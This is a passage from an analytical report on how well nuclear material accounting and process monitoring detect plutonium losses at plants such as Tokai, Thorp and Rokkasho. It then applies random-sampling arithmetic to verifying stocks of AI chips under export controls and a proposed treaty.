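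The 28 kg result depends on a year that the inspector knows was free of losses. Gupta and colleagues considered this realistic because the IAEA had reported no sign of diversion at any inspected plant since 1977. That argument is weak for a large plant that has relied on annual balances because, by their own estimate, such a balance can miss the loss of hundreds of kilograms. A period in which inspectors had independent reasons to trust the flow measurements, such as a supervised calibration, would be a better basis.

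A thief who knows the test could also take material in one period and return a smaller amount in a later one, which disturbs the pattern the test is designed to detect. Gupta and colleagues found that Page's test might be less sensitive to such thefts, and recommended applying several tests to the same data.

More tests also mean more false alarms, so Avenhaus and colleagues warned against using all the available tests at once. They proposed using two, one based on the running total of MUF and one on the residuals, with stricter thresholds to limit the combined false alarm probability. Together, these would detect most of the loss patterns they simulated, but would miss a small loss spread over the whole period.

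Frequent balances also force a thief to make many small thefts instead of one large one, as Smith, Stirpe and Shipley of Los Alamos pointed out in *Dynamic Accounting Systems*. They were designing a domestic system that combined accounting with physical protection, where every extra theft gives guards another chance to notice. This advantage matters less to the IAEA, because the state it is checking may control the guards.

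All these simulations also assume that the operator reports its measurements honestly. Avenhaus and colleagues state this assumption and note that in real safeguards, inspectors would have to verify the data. For NRTA, that means verifying the tank contents at every cut-off time, with the limited sampling that a running plant allows.

### Watching the tanks between balances

Operators already record tank levels, densities and flow rates to control the process, so process monitoring can use these records as a second source of evidence at little extra cost. A computer model predicts what each instrument should show. If 500 litres leave one tank, for example, about 500 litres should arrive in the next. The differences between predictions and measurements, called residuals, form a series that inspectors can test in the same way as a series of material balances. Burr and Hamada describe recent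 efforts to include such data in nuclear accounting.

How well this works depends on where the thief takes the plutonium. In the Karlsruhe model plant, the solution entering the process contains 1–2 g of plutonium per litre. To get 8 kg, the thief would have to remove 4,000 to 8,000 litres, which the level gauges would easily show. The purified product contains 250 g per litre, so 32 litres would be enough. If the thief replaced the missing solution with acid to keep the level steady, the density would change, and the instruments also record density.

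The records also contain timing errors, because flows start and stop slightly before or after the instruments take readings. In simulated data for one tank, these mismatches alone made the volume appear to change by between −1% and 2%, and the same thing happens in real plants. In a tank holding 50 kg of plutonium, an apparent change of 2% is 1 kg.

Process monitoring also gives a high detection probability only for the diversion routes that its designers have modelled. It is best at showing sudden or unusual events within hours, well before the next balance closes. It has much the same difficulty as the balances in detecting the slowest thefts. A thief taking 160 g of plutonium a week would remove about two-thirds of a litre of purified product, or less than 0.1% of a 1,000-litre tank.

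## Has near-real-time accountancy met the detection goal in real plants?

Records from real plants do not show that NRTA can detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. None of the plants described here is known to have had plutonium stolen, so their records cannot give a detection rate. But they show how long operators and inspectors took to explain large discrepancies, and whether NRTA helped.

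The closest thing to a direct test is a set of old operating data from the Barnwell plant, which includes deliberate removals of material. Burr, DeMuth and colleagues (2012) report in *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards* that problems with these data made them less useful than researchers at several American national laboratories had hoped.

### The Tokai reprocessing plant

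The Tokai plant, where IAEA inspections began in 1977, could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, an eighth of Rokkasho's design capacity. Researchers studied NRTA there from 1978, and Ehinger and Johnson say it came into use in 1991. An IAEA conference abstract by Richet (2014), *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, gives the year as 2000. The plant was shut from 1997 to 2000, so the later date may refer to a new version introduced at the restart, but neither source explains the difference.

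NRTA let inspectors see each month's MUF earlier, but they found the software hard to use and regularly had to interpret and follow up its results. More seriously, the tests depend on estimates of the operator's measurement errors, and the operator had no reliable ones.

Tokai's small size made the accounting easier. By early 2003, it had separated 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of fuel, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That is an average of about 270 kg a year. With the IAEA's standard error of 1%, even an annual balance could reliably detect a loss of about 9 kg, close to one SQ. At full capacity, the figure would have been about 23 kg. (These are original calculations.)

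Even so, a much larger discrepancy built up from 1977 onward. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium in the fuel it received than the reactor operators had calculated when they sent it. This gap, called a shipper-receiver difference, amounted to nearly 26 SQs.

In April 2003, Japan's science ministry published a revised figure of 59 kg, with this explanation of the rest:

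| Part of the 206 kg | Plutonium | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck to chopped fuel cladding | 12 kg | Neutron measurements with a detector developed with Los Alamos |
| Lost to radioactive decay before the fuel was dissolved | 29 kg | Decay before 1994, which the accounts had left out |
| Washed into liquid waste with residue from filters | 106 kg | Analysis of the waste tanks and of waste already sent to be turned into glass |
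| Remaining difference | 59 kg | Subtraction |

The ministry judged that errors in the measurements and reactor calculations could account for the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of all the plutonium processed. The IAEA confirmed the revised figure, but 59 kg is more than seven SQs. Lyman asked how officials could give such precise figures for plutonium in cladding and waste, which are hard to measure. The ministry's report describes the methods but gives no margins of error. A 10% error in the figure for liquid waste would be more than an SQ.

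NRTA was in use before the disclosure, whichever starting date is right, but it could not show how much plutonium was in the filter residue. It tests the chemical process's material balance, which begins at the input accountability tank, and the plutonium in the residue bypassed that tank.

Random sampling did more to settle the matter. In 1996, the IAEA and Japan agreed that inspectors would take random samples from the waste tanks. The results, which the IAEA gave to the Japanese authorities in 1998, differed from the operator's figures. The operator then improved how it prepared and analysed samples, as UN News describes in *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA said throughout that it was confident nobody had diverted plutonium. The correction still came seven years after the agreement, and the ministry admitted that it had taken too long.

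### Powder in the gloveboxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, on the same site, makes fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxide. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. Los Alamos helped design a detector to measure this hold-up inside the gloveboxes, but its measurements had an error of about 15%.

By 1994, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, according to Lyman. If all of it was hold-up, a 15% error would be about 10 kg, so the detector could not rule out the loss of an SQ. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994.

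The operator then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced old gloveboxes, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996, it announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg. That could still be more than an SQ, as Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

By Richet's account, the plant did not have NRTA until 1999, so this was not a failure of NRTA. It is also unclear whether NRTA would have helped much. The powder had built up at an average of roughly 1 kg a month from the start, and NRTA is worst at detecting slow losses that begin with the first balance. More importantly, everyone already knew that the books did not balance. They disagreed about whether the missing plutonium was still in the gloveboxes, and no statistical test of the accounts could have settled that.

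A French fuel plant in Cadarache had a similar problem. When it closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, cleanup workers had collected 22 kg and expected a total of as much as 39 kg. As at Tokai, they found the extra plutonium by taking the equipment apart. Kuperman and colleagues do not say whether the plant used NRTA.

### What NRTA did at the fuel plant later

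*Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, describes a later use of NRTA at the Tokai fuel plant, a monthly test of the section that makes fuel pellets. If the result is acceptable, inspectors can cut their verification sample to about a third.

This saves work, but it makes detection depend heavily on the NRTA test. Suppose that the full sample covers a small share of the items and has a 90% chance of including a defective one. A sample a third as large has only about a 54% chance. If the thief is taking too little for NRTA to notice, the test will usually give an acceptable result, and inspectors will take the smaller sample just when they need the larger one. (The percentages are original calculations.)

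The plant's operator also worked out how inspectors could sample at random while the plant was running. Until then, it had stopped production for 25 days a year so that inspectors could check material in storage. Under the new plan, inspectors would announce a visit at 8:30 a.m., and the plant's computer would produce a list of every item within about 20 minutes. They would choose their sample before material began to move at 9:00. If they chose an item already in a glovebox, it would stay under portable cameras until processing ended and they could measure it.

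This can work because the powder and pellets travel in separate, numbered containers, unlike the solution in a reprocessing plant.

### The leak at Thorp

The strongest evidence against NRTA comes from Thorp, a large commercial reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain. In 2001, British Nuclear Fuels, which ran the plant, and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, told an IAEA symposium that NRTA there was "fully operational".

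In 2004, a feed pipe to one of the plant's two input accountability tanks began to leak. Lyman reports that 83.4 cubic metres of solution escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs. Nobody noticed for about eight months. In March 2005, the company's safeguards department found an unusual shipper-receiver difference, and staff confirmed the leak in April.

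On average, the plant lost track of about 24 kg of plutonium a month. Euratom had the same detection goal as the IAEA, one SQ within one month. It also had access to the plant's process data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that Euratom noticed the leak before the operator did.

He concluded that the 2001 claim had been a bluff. The company's own review gave him grounds, because it described the accounting system as a way to produce overall balances, not to track material in near real time. The review recommended adding such tracking.

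Part of the failure may have a less damning explanation, because the solution leaked before it reached the accountability tank. If NRTA covered only the chemical process after that tank, the lost solution never entered its accounts, and its tests could have worked properly without detecting the leak. In that case, the shipper-receiver difference was the right check, but that comparison relies on reactor calculations and came too late.

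Even on this reading, Thorp reflects badly on process monitoring. At the concentration of the leaked solution, 8 kg of plutonium would fill about 3,500 litres. Level gauges should reveal the removal of that much liquid, yet some 24 times as much escaped before anyone acted. The leak was an accident, so nobody was falsifying data to hide it.

An unexplained difference in the accounts prompted staff to look for the missing solution, but only finding it settled the matter.

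### What Rokkasho adds

When Japan decided to build Rokkasho, the IAEA had no model for safeguarding a plant of that size. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, along with the IAEA and the European Commission, discussed how to do it in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing). Japan paid for much of the forum.

LASCAR recommended NRTA but also called for more accurate measurements. It advised the IAEA to add unattended instruments, surveillance, an on-site laboratory and early checks of the plant's design. Ehinger and Johnson say that the people planning Rokkasho's safeguards always recognised that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of an SQ. The planners therefore wanted separate evidence that the operator was running the plant as declared.

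| Measure at Rokkasho | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems | A record of most material from the fuel pond to the oxide powder | Hundreds of signals to authenticate, maintain and interpret |
| About 70 surveillance systems with cameras | Evidence of how fuel, waste drums and containers move | Inspectors need a great deal of time to review the images |
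| On-site laboratory | Quick analysis, with less opportunity to tamper with samples in transit | The IAEA shares it with state inspectors |
| Design checks | Evidence that pipes and tanks match the declared plans | Inspectors could not check everything, and much of the plant is now sealed off |
| Random visits at short notice | A chance to catch the operator departing from its declaration | They check operations, not the total amount of plutonium |

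The design checks help because a thief needs a way to get plutonium out. Inspectors traced important pipes and rechecked a random selection of features just before workers closed the radioactive cells. A laser scanner recorded the layout so that inspectors could later look for changes. Inspectors also took part in calibrating the tanks and observed three full calibration runs in the most important ones.

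Inspectors can also test waste samples for neptunium, americium and curium. The operator declares how much of each element it expects in every waste stream, and a change in their proportions might show that the operator was not running the process as declared.

Lyman objected to the laboratory because he believed that the IAEA had to share it with the operator. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the IAEA shares it with the Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out inspections for the Japanese government. This arrangement removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but some conflict remains because the IAEA is there to check the state as well as the operator. Ehinger and Johnson therefore call for procedures that let each party reach its own results.

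### Shared instruments

Independent instruments would have avoided many of these problems. But Rokkasho had limited space and access, and separate equipment for the operator, the state and the IAEA would have been expensive. The IAEA followed LASCAR's advice and shared many instruments, including some that belonged to the operator.

An inspector who uses someone else's instrument has to authenticate its data by confirming that they come from the right source and that nobody has changed, removed or replaced them. The order in which people see the results also matters, because an operator who knows what inspectors have measured can adjust its own declaration to match. A state that knows exactly how the monitoring works could help the operator defeat it.

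Most of the systems at Rokkasho had few or no authentication features when they were installed. Engineers had to add them later, which Ehinger and Johnson say increased the total cost significantly. These features included sealed enclosures, encryption, cable tests and comparisons between neighbouring tanks. Work on the inspectors' data system also started too late, so the operator had to make costly changes to the format of its declarations and how it sent them.

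Ehinger and Johnson conclude that each party should have its own instruments wherever possible. They suggest it might even have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment from the start. The saving from sharing equipment was estimated before anyone had added up the cost of making shared data trustworthy.

### The plan for J-MOX

J-MOX, under construction next to Rokkasho, will turn that plant's powder into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. The IAEA began planning its safeguards in 2005. In *J-MOX Project*, Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe a plan for more than 20 unattended systems for measuring nuclear material and more than 50 cameras. Software will analyse the data in near real time.

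Inspectors will verify the whole inventory at the main stocktaking and check plutonium in loose form between stocktakings. Instruments will monitor the flow continuously, from the arrival of the powder to the finished fuel. Much of the equipment is based on designs inspectors have used at the Tokai fuel plant.

The partners have learned part of the lesson about authentication. Since 2006, a joint committee of the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator has reviewed the requirements, designs and test plans for shared equipment before each stage goes ahead. But they still share equipment on a large scale. For example, the operator owns the system that will measure hold-up in gloveboxes, which caused the long dispute at Tokai, so the IAEA has to find a secure way to split the signal and authenticate its own copy.

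Delays are another difficulty, because equipment bought too early may deteriorate in storage and its software may be out of date before the plant opens. The IAEA based its first cost estimate on a plant that would open in 2012. Work began in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident and resumed on the main building only in September 2022.

By the end of July 2024, builders had completed about 17% of the work, according to Aomori Prefecture. A month later, the operator moved the completion date to fiscal 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*, 2024). Under the operator's latest plan, published in January (Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, 2026), J-MOX would make its first fuel in fiscal 2030, after a period of quality tests. That year's fuel would contain 2 tonnes of plutonium, or 250 SQs.

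That schedule depends on powder from Rokkasho, whose own opening has slipped repeatedly. J-MOX therefore offers a plan to study but no results.

### Are the detection goals a standard that plants can fail?

Critics and practitioners largely agree about what a large plant's accounts can detect. Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's Rokkasho project and later wrote about it with Ehinger, said in 2006 that even an overall measurement error of 0.7–0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal of detecting a loss of one SQ. Rokkasho would process 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity, so with that error the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 184–211 kg (an original calculation). Miller's figure was 246 kg.

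Analysts disagree about what it means for large plants to miss the detection goals. Miller treated the goals as performance standards. He argued that meeting them would keep international safeguards credible and help ensure that national accounting systems were strict enough to deter theft by insiders. Large plants fail by that standard, and Kuperman and colleagues conclude that countries should not build or expand them until safeguards can meet the goals.

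A defender of the IAEA can argue that missing the goals does not break the safeguards agreement, because the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning. On that reading, the public has no standard for deciding when a plant's safeguards are good enough.

For a while, the public could tell from the IAEA's relaxed target, the accountancy verification goal, roughly how large a loss each plant's accounts could realistically reveal.

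Some people described the removal of this goal as a return to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected that it hid an embarrassing weakness. Kuperman and colleagues criticise the IAEA for ever adopting the relaxed goal. Both criticisms have some merit, because a target of 246 kg for Rokkasho is far too weak to protect against the loss of one bomb's worth, and removing it did not make any instrument more accurate. Publishing both the SQ and the loss that a plant can realistically detect would have been more informative than publishing either alone.

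Some of the critics' evidence is weaker than it looks. Lyman takes the IAEA's unchanged 1% standard as a sign that measurements have barely improved since 1990, but that standard is only an old outer limit. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Rokkasho's additional measures had not yet been implemented, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority says the combined approach there dates from 2008 and includes short-notice visits. However, the plant has never operated commercially.

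Lyman also suggests accepting more false alarms, as people do at airports. This would do little to improve detection when a large plant's material balance covers a full year. With Miller's sigma-MUF of 75 kg, raising the false alarm probability from 5% to 20% would raise the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg from 6% to only about 23% (an original calculation). Nearly all the extra alarms would be false. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore a system or switch it off.

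### How much do the other measures add?

Practitioners argue that inspectors should judge the whole system, because a thief who escapes the accounts still has to get past cameras, tank monitors, design checks and unexpected visits. If two methods are independent, their chances of missing a theft multiply. With a detection probability A for the accounts and B for process monitoring, the combined probability is

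P = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)

Burr and colleagues use a hypothetical plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year to show how much monitoring can add. An operator could deliberately stop dissolving the fuel early, so that more plutonium leaves with the cladding waste. To divert 8 kg of plutonium in 30 days, the operator would need to dissolve about 99.4% of the fuel instead of 99.9%.

The plant's accounts are unlikely to show such a small change. But the operator would have to cut the normal 765-minute dissolving time by more than three and a half hours, and instruments that track the solution level in the dissolver would almost always distinguish such a short cycle from a normal one.

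The result is promising, but it relies on a model of the dissolver that nobody had validated and on the operator's description of the fuel, which the IAEA does not verify. A thief could instead remove plutonium in solvent later in the process. When Burr and colleagues simulated this, the change in flow was smaller than the flow meter's 1% error, and they concluded only that monitoring might detect it.

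This is why combined assurance has no single agreed detection probability. Suppose that the accounts have a 17% chance of detecting a theft, as in the earlier example plant with weekly balances. If process monitoring has a 95% chance of detecting one route, the combined probability for that route is 96%. If it has only a 5% chance of detecting another, the combined probability there is 21%. A well-informed thief will take the second route, so the system is only as good as its coverage of the routes that its designers have thought of least. (These are original calculations.)

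The formula also assumes the methods are independent. At Rokkasho, NRTA and process monitoring use many of the same tank instruments, so one false or faulty reading can cause errors in both. Burr and colleagues were developing other methods for such cases.

More instruments also bring more false alarms. If 50 independent systems each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round of checks, about 40% of rounds would have at least one. Burr and colleagues had not settled the false alarm rate of a complete system, because nobody had yet developed one that allowed for the large number of tests. They also wrote that nobody had a well-developed way to measure how much process monitoring adds to safeguards overall.

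The additional measures can still provide evidence that a material balance cannot, such as a camera recording of an undeclared container leaving a cell. But the claim that all the measures together are adequate rests mainly on expert judgement, and an outsider cannot test it the way Miller tested the accounts.

### Dependence on a cooperative state

The team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards called "open and full cooperation between all parties" the most important factor in its success. Japan paid a large part of LASCAR's costs. The operator built scale models of its equipment and cut parts out of an installed tank when the IAEA asked. The operator and the Japanese authorities also helped develop many of the instruments the IAEA uses.

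Kuperman and Lyman see this as a basic weakness, because safeguards matter most when a state may be hiding something. Such a state could delay providing design information, restrict access or claim a need to protect commercial secrets. Even states with no apparent plan to build weapons sometimes use these tactics. In 2004, Brazil used walls and coverings to hide equipment at its Resende enrichment plant from inspectors, until it reached an agreement with them later that year.

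The IAEA can count a refusal of access against a state by giving less weight to its declarations, keeping stricter inspection goals and reporting the lack of access. In Japan, it could relax some goals partly because it had concluded every year since 2003 that the country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The critics doubt that the IAEA can be confident of finding every hidden facility, and Lyman notes that the agency's own head of safeguards had conceded this.

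The IAEA can treat a refusal as a warning that something may be wrong, but not as a substitute for a measurement. At the Tokai fuel plant, in a country that supported safeguards, inspectors had to wait more than two years after the dispute became public for the operator to clean out the gloveboxes. They could not have opened the gloveboxes without the operator's agreement.

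## Would random sampling work for a large stock of AI chips?

Governments have two reasons to count AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips and wants to know whether they stay where the buyer said they would. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Some researchers also want treaties to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems, which takes thousands of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would keep all but the smallest groups of chips in declared, monitored buildings. In both cases, inspectors start with a list of chips and must check whether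 any are missing.

For an inspector, a chip is more like a fuel assembly than like plutonium powder. It is a separate item with its own serial number, and it is either there or not. Nobody can remove 0.2% of every chip, so the theft of 4 g from each of 2,000 cans has no equivalent. Counting also has no calibration error that grows with the stock. (A user could divert a little computing time from every chip, but a count of the hardware would not reveal that.)

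A large stock does not by itself stop random sampling from working, because the sample size needed depends almost entirely on the share of chips that are missing. If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of 1 million, then by the standard sample-size formula, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The inspector would still need to check 300 if 100,000 were missing from 10 million.

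The size of the stock matters when the number of chips worth detecting stays the same as the stock grows. This number is the quantity of concern. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips from 5 million, the inspector needs about 15,000 checks. The table gives approximate sample sizes. (Unless a source is named, the calculations for chips here and below are original.)

| Missing chips | 1 million in stock, 50% detection | 1 million, 95% | 5 million, 50% | 5 million, 95% |
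|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 | 300 | 350 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 148,000 |

As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors must check a number of chips equal to three times the total stock divided by the number missing. Even 15,000 checks may be practical if each only involves reading a serial number. But these figures assume that inspectors select each chip independently, notice whenever a selected chip is missing, and have an accurate list of the stock.

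### How many chips are there?

Nobody has a complete register of the world's AI chips. In July 2026, a *New York Times* article quoted by the newsletter *Weekly* put the number in data centres at about 20 million and predicted that it would double roughly every nine months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company reports, analysts' figures and news coverage.

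Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, and most of its individual estimates have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. Even a 5% error in a total of 20 million would be a million chips. Comparing estimated sales with declared stocks therefore could not show whether 10,000 chips were missing, so inspectors would need the manufacturers' own records.

Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents. That is about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly 44 million, but in January Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the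 total at "more than 15 million".

If there are 20 million physical chips, the average one has about the computing power of two H100s. A quantity of concern defined by computing power therefore amounts to fewer modern chips than H100s, and a smaller number is harder to find by sampling.

The stock is concentrated, which would help inspectors. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a few owners could supply most of the list. By January 2026, Amazon and the AI company Anthropic had an estimated 1.3 million chips in two data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. But the rest is more scattered. The 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global computing power, so an inspector who visited all of them would still miss more than half.

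### Four racks are not 288 chips

If someone removed the 10,000 missing chips as whole racks, an inspector visiting a data centre would learn no more from reading every serial number in a rack than from reading one. Some racks hold 72 chips, so four racks would provide 288 readings, nearly the 300 that the plan requires. But only 1% of the racks would be affected, so four random racks would have only a 4% chance of including one.

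The chance of detection depends on how the chips were removed. The table shows the chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips by reading every serial number in four racks chosen at random from about 13,900.

| How the 10,000 chips left | Racks affected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole racks of 72 | 139 | 4% |
| 8 chips from each rack affected | 1,250 | 31% |
| 1 chip from each rack affected | 10,000 | 99% |

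An inspector can avoid this problem by reading one random serial number in each of 288 random racks, which gives roughly a 95% chance of detection in all three cases. The number of readings is the same, but the inspector has to walk to 288 racks instead of four.

The same thing happens with whole sites. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 20 data centres and all 10,000 missing chips came from one of them. An inspector who visits five sites and checks 60 chips at each makes 300 checks but has only a 25% chance of visiting the right site. Checking 15 chips at each of the 20 sites also takes 300 checks and has a 96% chance of detection. Travelling to every site may therefore cost more than the checks.

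### What if every site passes?

A scheme could instead set a separate detection goal for each site. In a data centre with 50,000 chips, 14 checks are enough for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000. If someone takes only 500 chips from each of the 20 sites, 14 checks at each site have about a 13% chance of finding a missing chip there.

If one organisation inspects all 20 sites and treats a missing chip at any of them as an alarm, its 280 checks still have a 94% chance of detecting the loss. Under these conditions, splitting the theft helps the thief little, as with nuclear strata. It helps much more if separate authorities inspect the sites without sharing results, or if each site is allowed to leave a few hundred chips unaccounted for.

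Small sites are another weakness. A plan designed to detect the loss of 10,000 chips from any one site would require no checks at a data centre with only 5,000, so two such sites could lose all their chips without detection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places could be used together for one large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

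Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a similar problem when chips are split among owners. Several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips to a forbidden project, perhaps because their government forces them to. An audit of any one company would probably miss the chips it contributed. He proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock, which takes many more checks.

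### Fake chips and dead chips

A serial number proves little if someone has moved it to another object. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

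If inspectors sometimes mistake a substitute for the real chip, they need a larger sample. If 10,000 chips in a million are missing, the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection grows as follows.

| Chance that a check recognises a substitute | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 20% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 6,000 |

If the substitutes always pass inspection, no sample is large enough to detect them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether equipment works and to check labels for tampering. They suggest screening chips quickly by serial number and confirming a chip's identity with a cryptographic test while it is switched on. Modern AI chips contain a secret key for this purpose, and the key is much harder to copy than a label.

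This resembles the IAEA's practice of checking many items quickly and a few precisely, and it has the same weakness. Suppose inspectors read 300 serial numbers but switch on only 30 of the chips. Only those 30 tests can detect replicas with perfect labels, so the chance of detection is 26%.

Video checks are cheaper than visits but easier to fool. In one version, an auditor directs an employee with a camera around the data centre and asks to see particular serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can generate a false video feed. They recommend unpredictable instructions, such as asking the employee to hold up a code. If auditors recognised half the substitutes by video and all of them on a visit, the video check would need twice as large a sample, but it could still be cheaper.

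### Honest mismatches

A count has no measurement error, but the list can be wrong because chips fail and owners replace them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Scher and colleagues would require countries to update their registers at least every 90 days. At that rate of replacement, if owners recorded replacements only at those updates, about 0.11% of the entries would be out of date just before each one, or about 1,100 in a stock of a million chips.

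If a single mismatch counted as detection, as under the IAEA's rule, 300 checks of this stock would cause a false alarm about 28% of the time. If inspectors could not resolve the mismatches, they would have to tolerate one or two. They would then need about 570 checks to maintain a 95% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips while keeping the false alarm probability below 5%.

Honest mismatches matter much more when the quantity of concern is a tiny share of the stock. A loss of 1,000 chips from 5 million is 0.02%, less than a fifth of the share of outdated entries. Detecting it would take roughly 300,000 checks instead of 15,000, even if inspectors knew the replacement rate exactly. If the true rate were a fifth higher than they thought, they could not tell the extra mismatches from 1,000 missing chips, however many checks they made. An unknown replacement rate thus has the same effect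 as a systematic error in a nuclear measurement.

Unlike a measurement error, though, each mismatch has a cause that inspectors can investigate. They can ask to see the broken chip or proof of its destruction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this easier, because it would count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. If owners kept good repair records, few mismatches would remain unexplained.

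### How many missing chips are too many?

The IAEA's significant quantity is disputed but has a physical basis, and there is no agreed equivalent for chips. How many chips are dangerous depends on what someone could train with them, how long the training could take and how efficient the training methods are. Scher and Thiergart say that their approach depends on how many chips should cause concern, and that this is still an open question.

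Other proposals give or imply very different numbers:

- Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year.
- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.
- Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

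The limit of 16 follows from the treaty's cap on training, which would prohibit runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly below the amount used for some leading models in 2025. The treaty's proposers estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that amount. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own them. The proposers expect even this limit to be hard to enforce and say it might have to fall to eight.

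The number 16 is a limit on undeclared groups, not a target for random sampling, but it shows how much the choice of target matters. The table combines their training times with the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection in a world stock of 20 million chips. It treats every chip as an H100 and uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Missing chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Checks needed | Inspectors, with one round a year |
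|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 600 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 6,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 60,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 117 days | 590,000 | 590 |
| 16 | 2 years | 3.4 million | 3,400 |

A group of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's training limit in less than two weeks, so a yearly check would find the missing chips long after the training had finished. Checking every month would take twelve times as many inspectors. The number of inspectors needed therefore depends on how quickly missing chips must be detected, as well as on the number of chips.

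Shavit would use sampling to detect a forbidden training run instead of counting chips. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of the model it was training, and inspectors would look for a chip that had taken part in the run. If a run of *H* operations lasts *T* days and each chip performs *a* operations per day, the run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. This number replaces the number of missing chips in the sampling formula. Inspectors also have to allow for chips that recorded nothing, but if chips record one trace every ten days on average, about 95% of those in use would record at least one in a month.

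His results also vary enormously with the size of the run. For a world stock of 10 million chips and a 90% chance of detection, he calculates that inspectors would need

- 2.4 million checks a year for a run as large as the one that produced GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which ten H100s could complete in a year;
- 77,000 for a run about 30 times larger;
- 58 for a run more than 40,000 times larger than GPT-3's, which would need about 412,000 H100s for a year.

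Small runs are hard to detect for the same reason that small thefts from a large store are. Shavit therefore thinks worldwide sampling would be feasible only for the largest runs.

Any fixed sample size would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the chip stock doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold a year. The sample needed to detect a project of fixed capability would therefore grow about 7.5-fold a year, even without faster chips. To slow this growth, the draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods and let the governing council cap chip production.

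A scheme could instead aim to detect only projects that compete with the most advanced ones. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A hidden project that kept pace with this growth would need a roughly constant or growing share of the stock, so the sample would not have to grow. But the scheme would not be designed to detect smaller projects, even if better methods let them match systems that governments had once considered dangerous.

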